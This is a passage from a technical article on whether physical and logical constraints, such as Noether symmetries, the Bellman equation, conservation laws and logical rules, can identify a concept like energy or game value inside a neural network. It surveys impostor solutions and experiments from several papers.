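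Researchers can design the data to rule out some of these impostors, but only those they have already thought of. Wetzel and colleagues gave every simulated planet the same mass, so mass could not help to tell trajectories apart. Changing the background colour halfway through a clip makes that colour violate the relation.

A push is more general because it excludes everything that is constant for the whole clip, including quantities nobody has thought of. If someone taps the bob during the clip, its energy usually changes, while its mass, the background and the clip number do not. A researcher can then require the reading to change at the tap and stay constant otherwise. This requirement still allows $h(E)$.

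### What Noether's theorem adds

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that continuous symmetries of a physical system correspond to conserved quantities. Symmetry under rotation gives angular momentum, and symmetry under shifts in time gives energy. Hänni asked whether a known symmetry could be turned into a constraint on a feature. It can, with the help of the *Poisson bracket*, an operation on two functions of the positions $q_i$ and momenta $p_i$:

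$$\{f,g\} = \sum_i \left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial q_i}\frac{\partial g}{\partial p_i} - \frac{\partial f}{\partial p_i}\frac{\partial g}{\partial q_i}\right).$$

In Hamiltonian mechanics the energy function $H$ determines how the system moves, and any function $f$ of the state changes at the rate $\{f,H\}$. A quantity $c$ is therefore conserved exactly when $\{c,H\}=0$. If $c$ takes the place of $H$, it generates a different motion, in which $f$ changes at the rate $\{f,c\}$. The Noether constraint requires this motion to be the known symmetry, so for every position $q_i$ and momentum $p_i$, the brackets $\{q_i,c\}$ and $\{p_i,c\}$ must equal the rates at which the symmetry changes $q_i$ and $p_i$.

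For a planet moving in a plane, rotation at unit speed changes $x$ at the rate $-y$ and $y$ at the rate $x$, and it changes $p_x$ and $p_y$ in the same way. The constraint becomes four equations:

$$\frac{\partial c}{\partial p_x} = -y,\qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial p_y} = x,\qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial x} = p_y,\qquad \frac{\partial c}{\partial y} = -p_x.$$

Their solution is

$$c = x\,p_y - y\,p_x + \text{constant},$$

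which is the angular momentum with the correct scale and sign. The same reasoning works for any symmetry that has a solution. Two solutions have the same partial derivatives, so their difference has zero gradient and must be constant on a connected space of states. nLab's *momentum map*, an entry in an online mathematics reference, gives the general statement: a motion of this kind determines its generating function up to a locally constant function.

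The constraint rules out the earlier false candidates. The square of the angular momentum generates a rotation at the rate $2L$ instead of 1. For the weight on a spring, $h(E)$ generates motion round the correct circles at $h'(E)$ times the true speed, so requiring the true motion forces $h(E) = E + \text{constant}$. The mass and the background colour do not depend on position or momentum, so they generate no motion.

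Quantities such as mass can still enter through the constant, which may differ between planets of different masses because each mass has its own space of states. Angular momentum plus seven times the mass therefore passes the test.

Requiring conservation laws to have zero Poisson bracket with one another helps to count them but does not identify the energy. The survey *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves* (2025) notes that a system with $d$ degrees of freedom has at most $d$ independent laws that meet this requirement. But if $\{E,L\}=0$, then $\{E+L,\,E-L\}=0$ as well, so $E+L$ and $E-L$ meet it just as $E$ and $L$ do.

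The Noether constraint requires a lot of prior knowledge. The researcher must know which coordinates are positions and which are momenta, because using velocities instead of momenta gives the angular momentum divided by the mass. They must also know how fast the symmetry changes each coordinate and how the probe's reading responds to small changes in the physical state. For a network that takes in video, finding that response requires a way to turn states into frames. Some systems also lack the necessary structure. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* points out that general dynamics need not have a natural Poisson bracket.

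Anyone who knows all of this can usually solve the equations on paper, as above, and compute the angular momentum of every training example. The constraint determines the concept almost completely, but using it requires roughly the knowledge needed to produce labels.

### When the Bellman equation has one solution

An agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions. Once the policy is fixed, the environment moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Let $P$ be the matrix of these probabilities, $r$ the list of expected rewards in each state, and $V$ the list of values. The Bellman equation is then

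$$V = r + \gamma P V.$$

*Theorem.* If $r$, $P$ and $\gamma$ are known and $\gamma<1$, exactly one $V$ satisfies the equation.

*Proof.* The value function is one solution. Suppose $V$ and $W$ are both solutions, and let $D = V-W$. Subtracting the two equations removes the reward and leaves $D = \gamma P D$. Let $M$ be the largest absolute value in $D$. Every entry of $PD$ is a weighted average of entries of $D$, so none exceeds $M$ in size. Hence $M \le \gamma M$, and since $\gamma<1$, $M$ must be zero. ∎

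This result is much stronger than any obtained from a symmetry, because it fixes the scale, the sign and the zero point. But the proof uses the reward, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar agent may not know.

*Theorem.* If the reward is unknown, every function $V$ satisfies the Bellman equation for some reward.

*Proof.* Choose any $V$ and set $r = V - \gamma P V$. The equation then holds, and by the first theorem $V$ is the value function for this reward. ∎

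The Bellman equation doesn't exclude strange games. For example, the number of pieces on a chessboard is the value function of a game that pays one point for each capture and one for each piece left at the end.

Observing an agent's choices narrows down its reward but does not determine it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study agents that receive a bonus for acting unpredictably. Such agents take every available action with some probability, and better actions more often. Cao and colleagues prove that for any policy of this kind and any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward makes the policy optimal and $v$ its value function. With 10 states and 4 actions, for example, the reward consists of 40 numbers, but the policy contains only 30 independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The remaining 10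 correspond to the values of the 10 states.

### A five-state random walk

Researchers often know something about the reward without knowing all of it. In many games, for instance, they know that the reward is zero until the end. A small random walk shows how much this partial knowledge helps.

A token moves on a line of five states, numbered 0 to 4. From states 1, 2 and 3 it moves left or right with equal probability. The game ends at 0, a loss, or at 4, a win. There is no reward before the game ends, and since the game always finishes, we can set $\gamma=1$. The researcher does not know the rewards at the two ends.

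The Bellman equation applies to the three middle states:

$$V(i) = \tfrac12 V(i-1) + \tfrac12 V(i+1).$$

Rearranging gives $V(i+1)-V(i) = V(i)-V(i-1)$, so the values rise or fall in equal steps:

$$V(i) = a + b\,i.$$

Two numbers remain free. Antisymmetry alone also leaves two free, $V(0)$ and $V(1)$. Swapping the players sends state $i$ to $4-i$, so $V(4-i) = -V(i)$. This forces $V(2)=0$ and determines $V(3)$ and $V(4)$ from $V(1)$ and $V(0)$.

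If both relations hold, then $a + b(4-i) = -a - bi$, which gives $a=-2b$ and

$$V(i) = b\,(i-2).$$

The solution is unique up to scale and sign. Setting the value of a win to 1 gives $b=\tfrac12$.

| Candidate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Bellman | Antisymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected result | −1 | −½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Chance of winning | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 | Yes | No |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | No |
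| Expected result cubed | −1 | −⅛ | 0 | ⅛ | 1 | No | Yes |
| Which side is ahead | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No | Yes |

The cube is one of the odd functions that Hänni named as alternatives to game value. The Bellman equation excludes it, which antisymmetry can't do. The probe that Dumas and colleagues proposed for game-playing agents would use the true rewards, but in this walk we only need to know that the middle states give no reward.

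The uniqueness depends on having only one kind of win. Suppose a second line of five states crosses the first, so that the two lines share a middle state. The ends of the first line are a win and a loss by knockout, and the ends of the second are a win and a loss on points. From the middle state, the token moves in each of the four directions with equal probability. Swapping the players exchanges the two ends of each line.

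The Bellman equation alone now leaves four free numbers, one for each ending, and adding antisymmetry reduces them to two. The solutions are $b(i-2)$ on the first line and $d(j-2)$ on the second, where $j$ numbers the states of the second line. The expected result has $b=d=\tfrac12$. The solution with $b=\tfrac12$ and $d=0$ also satisfies both constraints, but it measures only the chance of winning by knockout minus the chance of losing by knockout. With $b=\tfrac12$ and $d=-\tfrac12$, every win on points has the value of a loss.

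Chess has many such impostors. One is the expected material balance at the end of the game, which changes sign when equally skilled players swap sides. Before the game ends, its current value equals its average value after the next move. Another is the difference between the players' ratings, if the network receives them as input. This difference is constant throughout a game, so it satisfies the Bellman equation without reward, and it also changes sign when the players swap. Knowing that all wins have the same reward and all losses have the opposite reward would exclude both, but this is information about the reward.

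### The agent's own policy and optimal play

The value in these equations is the average result if the agent keeps playing as it does now. The *optimal value* $V^*$ is the result of playing as well as possible, and it satisfies a different equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a\ \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + \gamma V^*(s') \mid s,a\,\right],$$

where $a$ ranges over the available actions. With known rewards, transitions and a discount below one, this equation also has a unique solution.

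The expected result and the optimal value can differ greatly. Suppose the player in the random walk may choose the direction of each move but still tosses a coin. The expected result from state 1 is −½, while the optimal value is 1, because the player could walk to the winning end. In chess, perfect play by both sides makes every position a win, a draw or a loss, so $V^*$ is always 1, 0 or −1. An evaluation of 0.6 makes sense only as an expected result under imperfect play.

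The choice between the optimal value and the value under the current policy affects both the data needed and the constraints that apply. Records of an agent's own games are enough to test the equation for its current policy, but testing the optimal equation also requires data on the consequences of moves the agent did not make. In two-player games, antisymmetry holds for $V^*$ when each side plays optimally against the other. For the value under current play, it requires both sides to follow the same policy. For example, a strong program may be likely to beat a weak one from either side of the same position.

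### When a small error is misleading

The uniqueness theorem requires the Bellman equation to hold exactly in every state. A search on real data only makes the violations small in the states it has seen. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, show that this is a serious gap. They distinguish the *Bellman error*, the difference between the two sides of the equation, from the *value error*, the difference between an estimate and the true value. If $\Delta$ is the value error, the Bellman error is

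$$\epsilon(s) = \Delta(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta(s')].$$

Errors that have the same sign in neighbouring states therefore cancel. With $\gamma=0.99$, an estimate that is 100 too high everywhere has a Bellman error of only 1. An estimate that is randomly 1 too high or too low has the same Bellman error on average. More generally, Fujimoto and colleagues prove that when the average Bellman error is 1, the average value error can be anywhere between about 0.5 and 100.

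Antisymmetry rules out an estimate that is too high everywhere, but not errors that change sign when the players are swapped and vary slowly during a game, such as a multiple of the rating difference.

The problem is worse when data are missing. Fujimoto and colleagues give an example with two states and no rewards, so both true values are zero. If the dataset contains only the move from the first state to the second, assigning $C$ to the first and $C/\gamma$ to the second gives a Bellman error of exactly zero on the dataset, however large $C$ is. They prove that such solutions exist whenever the policy would lead from a situation in the dataset to one that is missing from it.

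They then tested the problem on five simulated robot tasks, using datasets from increasingly noisy versions of the policy they wanted to evaluate. One method minimised the Bellman error directly. The other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly fitted the values to targets computed from an earlier, frozen copy of the estimate. On the noisiest data for a humanoid robot, the direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, but its average value error was 63 per cent of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of 484 but a value error of 10 per cent. With data from the policy itself, both methods did well, with value errors of 6 and 2 per cent.

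These experiments trained whole networks, which have far more freedom than a linear probe. But a Bellman probe that only minimises violation of the Bellman equation resembles the less successful method. As with antisymmetry, even a linear probe has plenty of freedom when data are scarce.

Randomness in the environment adds another difficulty, known as the *double sampling problem*. In the random walk, the true value has zero Bellman error because the average of the next values equals the current one, but each move changes the value by ½. A loss that squares each observed change before averaging therefore gives the true value an error of ¼ at every step. A quantity that never changes during a game, such as the rating difference, gets zero, so minimizing this loss would select it over the value. To avoid this, the researcher has to average over several possible next states before squaring,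 which usually requires a simulator.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

A network may also hold the value for a different reward from the one the researcher has in mind. Engineers often add rewards to speed up training, which is called *reward shaping*. Careless shaping can change what the agent learns to do. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on the paper of the same name, Klassen (2016) describes an early case in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near its starting point.

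The original paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), identifies a form of shaping that is safe. Let $\Phi$ be any function of the state, called a *potential*, and add

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move. Over a long path from $s$, the intermediate potentials cancel and the additions sum to $-\Phi(s)$. This total does not depend on the actions, so it cannot change which of them is best. The new value function is

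$$V'(s) = V(s) - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell also prove a converse. Without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the reward except positive rescaling can make the learned policy worse in some environment.

Two agents can therefore behave identically and have different value functions. Suppose an engineer trains a chess program on results plus a potential of 0.1 per point of material, and sets the potential to zero once the game is over. In a position with an expected result of 0.6 and a material lead of five points, the program's value is $0.6-0.5=0.1$. In a level position with an expected result of 0.2, it is 0.2. The second position has the higher value because the program has already collected the reward for the material in the first. The value function is still antisymmetric, but a search that assumes no reward before the end would reject it.

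Klassen also mentions the extreme case, where the potential equals the optimal value. The shaped optimal value is then zero everywhere, so an agent could play perfectly even though its value has no variation for a probe to find.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out how much various kinds of evidence reveal about a reward. Their results assume unlimited data and a known environment:

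| Evidence | Changes to the reward it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of an agent that chooses better actions more often, by a known formula | Potential shaping; moving reward between possible next states without changing the average |
| Exact total reward of every complete episode | Potential shaping with zero potential at the start; rewards for moves that never occur |
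| Noisy comparisons between any two pieces of an episode | Rewards for impossible moves |
| Perfect comparisons between any two pieces of an episode | At least positive rescaling; rewards for impossible moves |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones. A perfect judge reveals only which of two options is better. A noisy judge who follows the assumed formula makes more mistakes when the options are closer in value, so the rate of mistakes also shows how far apart they are.

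Skalse and colleagues point out that an ambiguous reward is often harmless, because the same actions may be optimal under all the candidates. That helps someone training an agent, but the ambiguity is still a problem for someone looking for a value feature inside one. Combining sources can help if each determines something the other leaves open, as the two relations did in the random walk. For example, Cao and colleagues show that if two agents have the same reward but different discounts or sufficiently different environments, their policies together determine the reward up to an added constant.

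These guarantees depend on a correct model of the agent. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that most methods assume a constant discount per step, whereas people seem to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. A search that uses the Bellman equation with a fixed $\gamma$ makes the same assumption.

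### Utility and the expectation of anything

Utility theory offers a relation that needs no environment at all. A *lottery* gives each possible outcome some probability. If $pA+(1-p)B$ is the lottery that plays $A$ with probability $p$ and $B$ otherwise, an agent's utility should satisfy

$$u\big(pA+(1-p)B\big) = p\,u(A) + (1-p)\,u(B).$$

The expected number of red cars also satisfies this relation, as does the expectation of any other random variable. Let $X$ assign any number to each outcome, and let $u(A)$ be the average of $X$ under $A$. In the mixed lottery, each outcome's probability is $p$ times its probability under $A$ plus $1-p$ times its probability under $B$, so the average of $X$ is the same mixture of the two averages. With $n$ possible outcomes, every solution has this form, and the researcher can choose all $n$ numbers freely. These numbers are the utilities of the outcomes,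 and they determine the utility of every lottery.

The four axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed for rational preferences have the same weakness. Ranking lotteries by their expected number of red cars satisfies all of them:

- *Completeness.* Any two expectations can be compared.
- *Transitivity.* If one expectation exceeds a second and the second exceeds a third, the first exceeds the third.
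- *Independence.* Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, multiplies both expectations by the same positive number and then adds the same amount to each, which preserves their order.
- *Continuity.* If $B$ lies between $A$ and $C$, a mixture of $A$ and $C$ that is close enough to $A$ still ranks above $B$, and one close enough to $C$ ranks below it.

The theorem that utility is unique up to scale and zero point assumes that the agent's preferences are already known, so it does not help with a search for which ranking belongs to the agent.

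The agent's choices could settle this, since an agent that doesn't care about red cars will pass up lotteries that contain more of them. Skalse and colleagues show that knowing the agent's preference between every two lotteries over complete episodes would determine the total reward of an episode up to scale and zero point. The reward for each step would still be known only up to shaping by a potential that is equal across all starting states.

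## Networks trained from physical and logical constraints

The theory describes all the functions that satisfy a constraint, but it doesn't predict which of them gradient descent will find. Researchers can investigate this by training small networks from random weights on problems whose answers they already know. A constraint replaces some or all of the labels, and the researchers compare what the network learns with the true quantity. Such experiments test whether a constraint can select a concept, but they don't test whether a frozen network already contains it.

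### A falling pillow and a walking man

Stewart and Ermon filmed 65 throws of a pillow with a laptop webcam, which gave them 602 images. Their network had to estimate the pillow's height from a single frame. For each run of five consecutive frames, they fitted a parabola to the network's five outputs,

$$\hat y(t) = y_0 + v_0 t + a t^2,$$

where gravity fixed the curvature $a$ and the fit could choose the starting height $y_0$ and speed $v_0$. The loss was the total distance between the outputs and the parabola:

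$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \big|\hat y(t_i) - f(x_i)\big|.$$

On new images, the outputs had a correlation of 90.1 per cent with heights that Stewart and Ermon measured by hand. A network trained on such measurements reached 94.5 per cent.

This loss needs no non-collapse term, because a constant output gives a flat line, which doesn't fit a parabola with the required curvature. The fixed curvature also prevents the network from stretching the heights or turning them upside down. The zero point remains free. Stewart and Ermon concluded that nothing else did, but a thrown pillow also moves sideways at a nearly constant speed, so its height plus any multiple of its sideways position fits a parabola with the same curvature. The high correlation suggests that the network mostly avoided such mixtures.

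Stewart and Ermon next trained a network to find the horizontal position of a person walking at a roughly constant speed. With no gravity term, the constraint only requires the outputs to lie on a straight line over time. If $y$ is a correct sequence of positions, then $\lambda y + C$ satisfies the constraint for any $\lambda$ and $C$, including $\lambda = 0$, which makes the output constant. The network always converged to a constant until they added a term that rewarded variation within a sequence. That reward alone would have made the outputs grow without limit, so they also added a penalty for outputs outside the range from 0 to 10.

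With these terms the correlation reached 95.4 per cent, but only after Stewart and Ermon fitted a separate scale and offset to each trajectory. The outputs could therefore have increased from left to right in one scene and from right to left in another. A network trained with labels reached 80.5 per cent, which they attribute to overfitting on just 11 trajectories.

### Peach, Mario and other logical impostors

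Stewart and Ermon also generated images of up to four video-game characters, in which Mario always appeared if Peach did. They used this rule to train one network to detect Peach and another to detect Mario. Two networks that always output "yes" would satisfy the rule, so they added three terms to the loss. These terms required the outputs to stay the same when the image was reflected, vary across images, and use the three permitted combinations about equally often. Removing any of these terms made training fail.

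Even with all three, exact impostors remained. Each cell below gives the answers of the Peach network and the Mario network, in that order.

| Solution | Neither present | Only Mario present | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | no, no | no, yes | yes, yes |
| Mario network reports "both or neither" | no, yes | no, no | yes, yes |
| Networks report "no Mario" and "no Peach" | yes, yes | no, yes | no, no |

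In every row where the Peach network outputs "yes", the Mario network does too. There are six ways to assign the three permitted combinations to the three kinds of image, and if the kinds are equally common, the loss is the same for all six.

Stewart and Ermon identified the impostor in the second row and changed the architecture to exclude it. Each network had to base its answer on a single location in a 7 × 7 grid over the image. When the Peach network detected Peach, the Mario network couldn't use that location or the area around it. The Mario network therefore had no information about Peach, and couldn't distinguish images of Mario with Peach from images of Mario alone.

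This restriction doesn't seem to exclude the third row, the contrapositive of the rule, because each answer in that row depends on only one character. Even so, the trained networks described the 128 test images correctly. Perhaps such a network learns to detect a character more easily than its absence.

More recent systems that combine neural networks with logic have the same problem. In *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, Takemura and Inoue (2026) removed the labels for the digit 6 from a set of handwritten digits and supplied a rule instead: if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. A network can satisfy this rule by never calling an upside-down image a 9. The network trained with Semantic Loss called none of the upside-down sixes a 9 and recognised none of the sixes. DeepProbLog and NeurASP also recognised none,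 while DeepStochLog recognised 97.7 per cent and Takemura and Inoue's own method 92.3 per cent. All five systems had the same rule, so the difference must come from how each one turned it into a training signal.

For small problems, a computer can list the wrong meanings a network's outputs could take while still satisfying the rules, before anyone trains the network. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the meaning of each output as an unknown and search for every assignment that satisfies the rules. In one example, four outputs should stand for the digits 0 to 3, and the rules are that the outputs for 0 and 3 sum to 3, as do the outputs for 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one assignments satisfy both rules, and two well-chosen labels are enough to identify the right one. In another example, each of three outputs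 must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. Three assignments satisfy this rule, and one label is enough to identify the right one. They trace these ambiguities to symmetries in the rules.

However, a network may not find the right assignment even if it is the only one possible. Takemura and Inoue trained networks on sums of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, starting with four rules: 0+0=0, 0+1=1, 2+3=5 and 2+4=6. These rules allow three readings of the digits. For example, reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 also gives the right sums. Adding the rule 0+2=2 leaves only the correct reading. With this rule, a version of NeurASP improved from 41.1 to 97.4 per cent accuracy on individual digits. But Takemura and Inoue's method reached only 68.3 per cent, and a system called Logic Tensor Networks stayed at 19.1 per cent.

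According to *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025), extra terms like those of Stewart and Ermon, such as an entropy term or a requirement that the network reconstruct its input, also work only in limited settings. Its method instead compares inputs with a handful of labelled examples.

### Which conserved quantity a network finds first

In physics, a network often has several genuine conserved quantities to choose from. Wetzel and colleagues studied this choice with *Siamese networks*, which consist of two copies of a network with the same weights. Each copy reduces its input to a single number, and the pair computes

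$$F(x,x') = \sigma\big(w\,(f(x)-f(x'))^2 + b\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a sigmoid. The training target is 0 if the two inputs are observations of the same thing and 1 if they are not. A function $f$ that is invariant but differs between things is well suited to this task.

In their first experiment, the inputs were times and positions of events as recorded by observers in relative motion. Such observers disagree about when and where an event happened, but agree on the spacetime interval

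$$s^2 = -t^2 + x^2 + y^2 + z^2.$$

The network matched new pairs with about 92 per cent accuracy. To find out what $f$ had learned, Wetzel and colleagues fitted polynomials to it. Linear polynomials explained almost none of its variation, but quadratic ones explained 98.9 per cent, and the best fit was close to $88s^2 - 60$. When they gave every event the same interval, accuracy fell to 57 per cent, barely above chance. This is the expected result if there is no other invariant to find, although they point out that a network too weak to learn one would also fail.

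In the next experiment, with planets, the network learned angular momentum first, and its output did not correlate with energy until Wetzel and colleagues retrained it on planets with equal angular momentum. Similarly, with electric and magnetic fields, the network first learned $\mathbf{E}\cdot\mathbf{B}$, and learned the other invariant, $|\mathbf{E}|^2-|\mathbf{B}|^2$, only after they held $\mathbf{E}\cdot\mathbf{B}$ constant. Patel and Wetzel (2025) observed the same pattern with matrices in *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients*, where a network learned the trace, and learned the determinant only when trained on matrices with equal traces.

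Ease of computation may explain part of this order. Angular momentum is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs, while a planet's energy includes one over its distance from the star. The trace is a sum of matrix entries, while the determinant requires products. But both field invariants are simple quadratic expressions, so it is less clear why one came first. The search returned whichever invariant training reached first. To get a different one, the researchers had to know the unwanted invariant and hold it fixed, which is hard when nobody has identified it.

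The training still required supervision. Each pair of observations had a label indicating whether both came from the same trajectory, although the network was never given a planet's energy. Wetzel and colleagues describe the task as supervised learning. The labeled pairs are similar to contrast pairs, where the researcher knows how two inputs are related but not the value of either. The pairs from different trajectories also serve as a non-collapse term, because a constant $f$ could not tell the trajectories apart.

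### Energy with and without alignment

Bukowski, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction Is Not Physics*, tested whether conservation and a weaker non-collapse term would be enough to find energy. They simulated projectiles, pendulums and weights on springs, and trained a network $f$ to assign one number to each state $s$. Their loss was

$$\underbrace{\text{mean}\big(f(s_{t+1})-f(s_t)\big)^2}_{\text{consistency}} + \lambda_{\text{var}}\,\underbrace{\max\big(0,\ \varepsilon - \text{Var}[f(s_0)]\big)}_{\text{non-collapse}}.$$

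The consistency term penalises changes between neighbouring time steps. The non-collapse term applies only when the readings at the start of different trajectories have a variance below $\varepsilon$.

In a second version, they added an *alignment* term that compared $f$ with the true energy at the start of each trajectory, after rescaling both to have mean zero and standard deviation one. They then measured $R^2$, the squared Pearson correlation between $f$ and true energy, which is 1 if $f$ is any linear function of energy. They also trained a structured network, whose output was the sum of a function of position and a function of velocity.

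| System | No alignment | With alignment | Structured network, with alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projectile | 0.711 | 0.997 | 0.9999 |
| Pendulum | 0.00056 | 0.997 | 0.9999 |
| Spring | 0.00020 | 0.996 | 0.9999 |

Without alignment, the outputs for the pendulum and the spring were almost uncorrelated with energy. Bukowski and colleagues conclude that the network can learn conserved quantities but needs weak supervision to pick out energy. They trained the network only once per condition, so another random start might give different numbers.

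One of two possible explanations for the result is that the network learned a conserved quantity other than energy. For the pendulum and the spring, that would be some function $h(E)$ of energy. An increasing $h$ would normally correlate well with $E$, so $h$ would have to rise over some energies and fall over others, as $(E-10)^2$ does.

The other explanation is that the output was not conserved at all. The consistency term covers only steps of 0.005 seconds, during which almost nothing changes. Consider a network that simply reports the position of the weight on the spring. The spring has a stiffness of 10 and the weight a mass of 1, so half an oscillation takes about one second, which is also the length of a recording. The weight therefore ends up roughly opposite its starting point. But if the starting states are spread evenly around the cycle, the mean squared change per step is only

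$$10 \times 0.005^2 = 0.00025$$

times the variance of the position. Position would thus have a very low loss, even though it is far from conserved. It would also have no correlation with energy if positive and negative positions were equally common.

Another of their experiments shows that training can stop at a quantity that is not conserved. They fitted a weighted sum of simple formulas to the pendulum, with the alignment term switched on. After a short training run, the sum consisted mainly of the squared angular velocity, which is roughly the kinetic energy and drops to zero whenever the pendulum reverses direction. The sum's $R^2$ was 0.78, and it rose to 0.9998 with more data and twice as many passes through it.

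The paper reports only the failed networks' correlation with energy, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. Comparing the spread of $f$ within each trajectory with its spread between trajectories would show which it is, because a function like $(E-10)^2$ is constant along a trajectory, while position varies a lot.

The projectile is a separate case because it has more conserved quantities. Its horizontal velocity $v_x$ never changes, and neither do

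$$\tfrac12 v_y^2 + g y \qquad\text{and}\qquad x + \frac{v_x v_y}{g}.$$

The total energy is the first of these two expressions plus $\tfrac12 v_x^2$. An output that omitted this horizontal term would be perfectly conserved and could still have an $R^2$ of about 0.7.

Siamese training should discourage both kinds of failure. Wetzel and colleagues took their pairs from two different times on a trajectory, not just neighbouring steps, so a reading that drifted slowly could differ a lot within a pair. They also trained the network to give different readings to different trajectories. A function like $(E-10)^2$ does badly at this because it gives the same reading to energies equally far above and below 10. It still satisfies the non-collapse term in Bukowski and colleagues' loss, which requires only that the readings vary.

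### What the structured network could show

The structured network came closest to the true energy, but Bukowski and colleagues also trained it with the alignment term, so its score doesn't show whether the structure can replace the labels. A short calculation suggests that the structure could do so for the spring and the pendulum.

Suppose the network finds a conserved function $h(E)$ for the spring, where $E = \tfrac12 v^2 + 5x^2$. The architecture requires

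$$h(E) = T(v) + V(x).$$

Differentiate both sides with respect to $v$ and then $x$. The right-hand side becomes zero because neither term contains both variables, which leaves

$$h''(E)\cdot v\cdot 10x = 0.$$

So $h''(E)$ must be zero whenever the weight is moving and away from the centre, so $h$ must be linear. The same argument works for the pendulum. Conservation and the architecture together would determine the energy up to scale, sign and zero point, without energy labels.

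This wouldn't work for the projectile, because each of its conserved quantities above is already a function of velocity plus a function of position. Even for the spring, the argument requires exact conservation, and the network might still learn a function that is nearly constant over 0.005 seconds. Retraining the structured network without alignment would test this.

### Several laws at once

Later methods try to find all the conserved quantities of a system instead of just the first one they find. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (Wetzel, Ha and colleagues, 2025) reviews these methods as variations on a few interchangeable parts. ConservNet, for example, still requires a reading to stay constant along a trajectory, but gets its counterexamples by distorting that trajectory instead of taking another one. This made it less sensitive to noise than the Siamese method. Other methods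 search for several independent laws together or for laws with short formulas. One search for short formulas found a conserved quantity in atmospheric chemistry that specialists later verified and generalised.

*Neural deflation* finds the laws one at a time. In the version in *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws*, the loss for a new candidate $I$ at each state is

$$\frac{\cos^2\theta}{\|p\|^{2\alpha}}.$$

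Here $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient of $I$ and the direction in which the system moves. A conserved quantity doesn't change in that direction, so the angle is 90 degrees and the numerator is zero. Shrinking the output doesn't lower the loss, because the angle doesn't depend on scale. The vector $p$ is the part of the normalized gradient that is perpendicular to the gradients of all the laws found so far. If the candidate is a function of those laws, $p$ is zero and the loss becomes infinite. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the strength of this penalty.

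The search stops when adding another law makes the loss on new data jump. In a test reported in *Machine Learning of Nonlinear Waves*, the jump came at law $N+1$ for a system with $N$ independent laws of the required kind. For a system that conserved only energy, the jump always came at the second law.

The number of conserved quantities also depends on which states the data cover. Near any state where a system with $d$ variables is not at rest, there are $d-1$ independent conserved quantities, but most of them usually don't extend to the whole space. For example, if every point in a plane moves directly away from the origin, the ratio $y/x$ stays constant, but the only smooth conserved quantities on the whole plane are constants. *From Flow-Box Invariants to Global Conservation Laws* trained networks on squares centred at (2, 0). The loss stayed low until the square was large enough to include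 the origin, where a sharp peak appeared. A network trained on a narrow range of states can therefore learn a locally conserved quantity that wider data would exclude.

Even a complete set of conserved quantities doesn't identify the energy. In *Hamilton-Jacobi Networks*, Saltzis and Tefas (2026) trained an invertible network to turn a state and its time into numbers that stay constant along the trajectory. Running the network backwards then gives the state at any other time. They prove that the prediction error on the training data is zero exactly when these numbers are conserved, and that a large family of transformations can mix the numbers without changing any prediction.

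They trained on a spring, a pendulum and a chaotic system, then located the energy by fitting a polynomial in these numbers to known energies. The fit reached an $R^2$ of at least 0.944. The constraint had produced numbers that encoded the energy, but locating it still required the known energies as labels.

### Recovering a formula from an unknown scale

Wetzel and colleagues could read the spacetime interval off their network because its output was close to a linear function of the interval. In general, a network may compute $f = \varphi(g)$, where $g$ is a familiar quantity and $\varphi$ an unknown, possibly complicated, rescaling. Patel and Wetzel remove $\varphi$ by comparing gradients instead of values. By the chain rule,

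$$\nabla f = \varphi'(g)\,\nabla g.$$

The factor $\varphi'(g)$ is a single number at each input, so it changes the length of the gradient but not the line it points along. Dividing each gradient by its length removes the factor, except for its sign.

Suppose a spring has energy $E=\tfrac12(x^2+p^2)$ and is in the state $x=3$, $p=4$. The gradient of $E$ is $(3,4)$, which becomes $(0.6,0.8)$ when scaled to length 1. If the network has learned $E^3$ instead, its gradient is $468.75$ times as long but also becomes $(0.6,0.8)$ when scaled.

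Patel and Wetzel then used a genetic algorithm to combine and mutate formulas until their scaled gradients matched those of the network. In twelve experiments with matrices, moving particles and spacetime, they recovered the right formula each time, up to scale and sign, though some results were close approximations. For the spring they obtained $v^2+x^2$, which is twice the energy. But the algorithm returns a list of formulas, from simple and inaccurate to complicated and accurate, and they picked the one closest to the known answer. They note that the right formula is often where the error drops most steeply along the list, which could guide the choice when nobody knows the answer.

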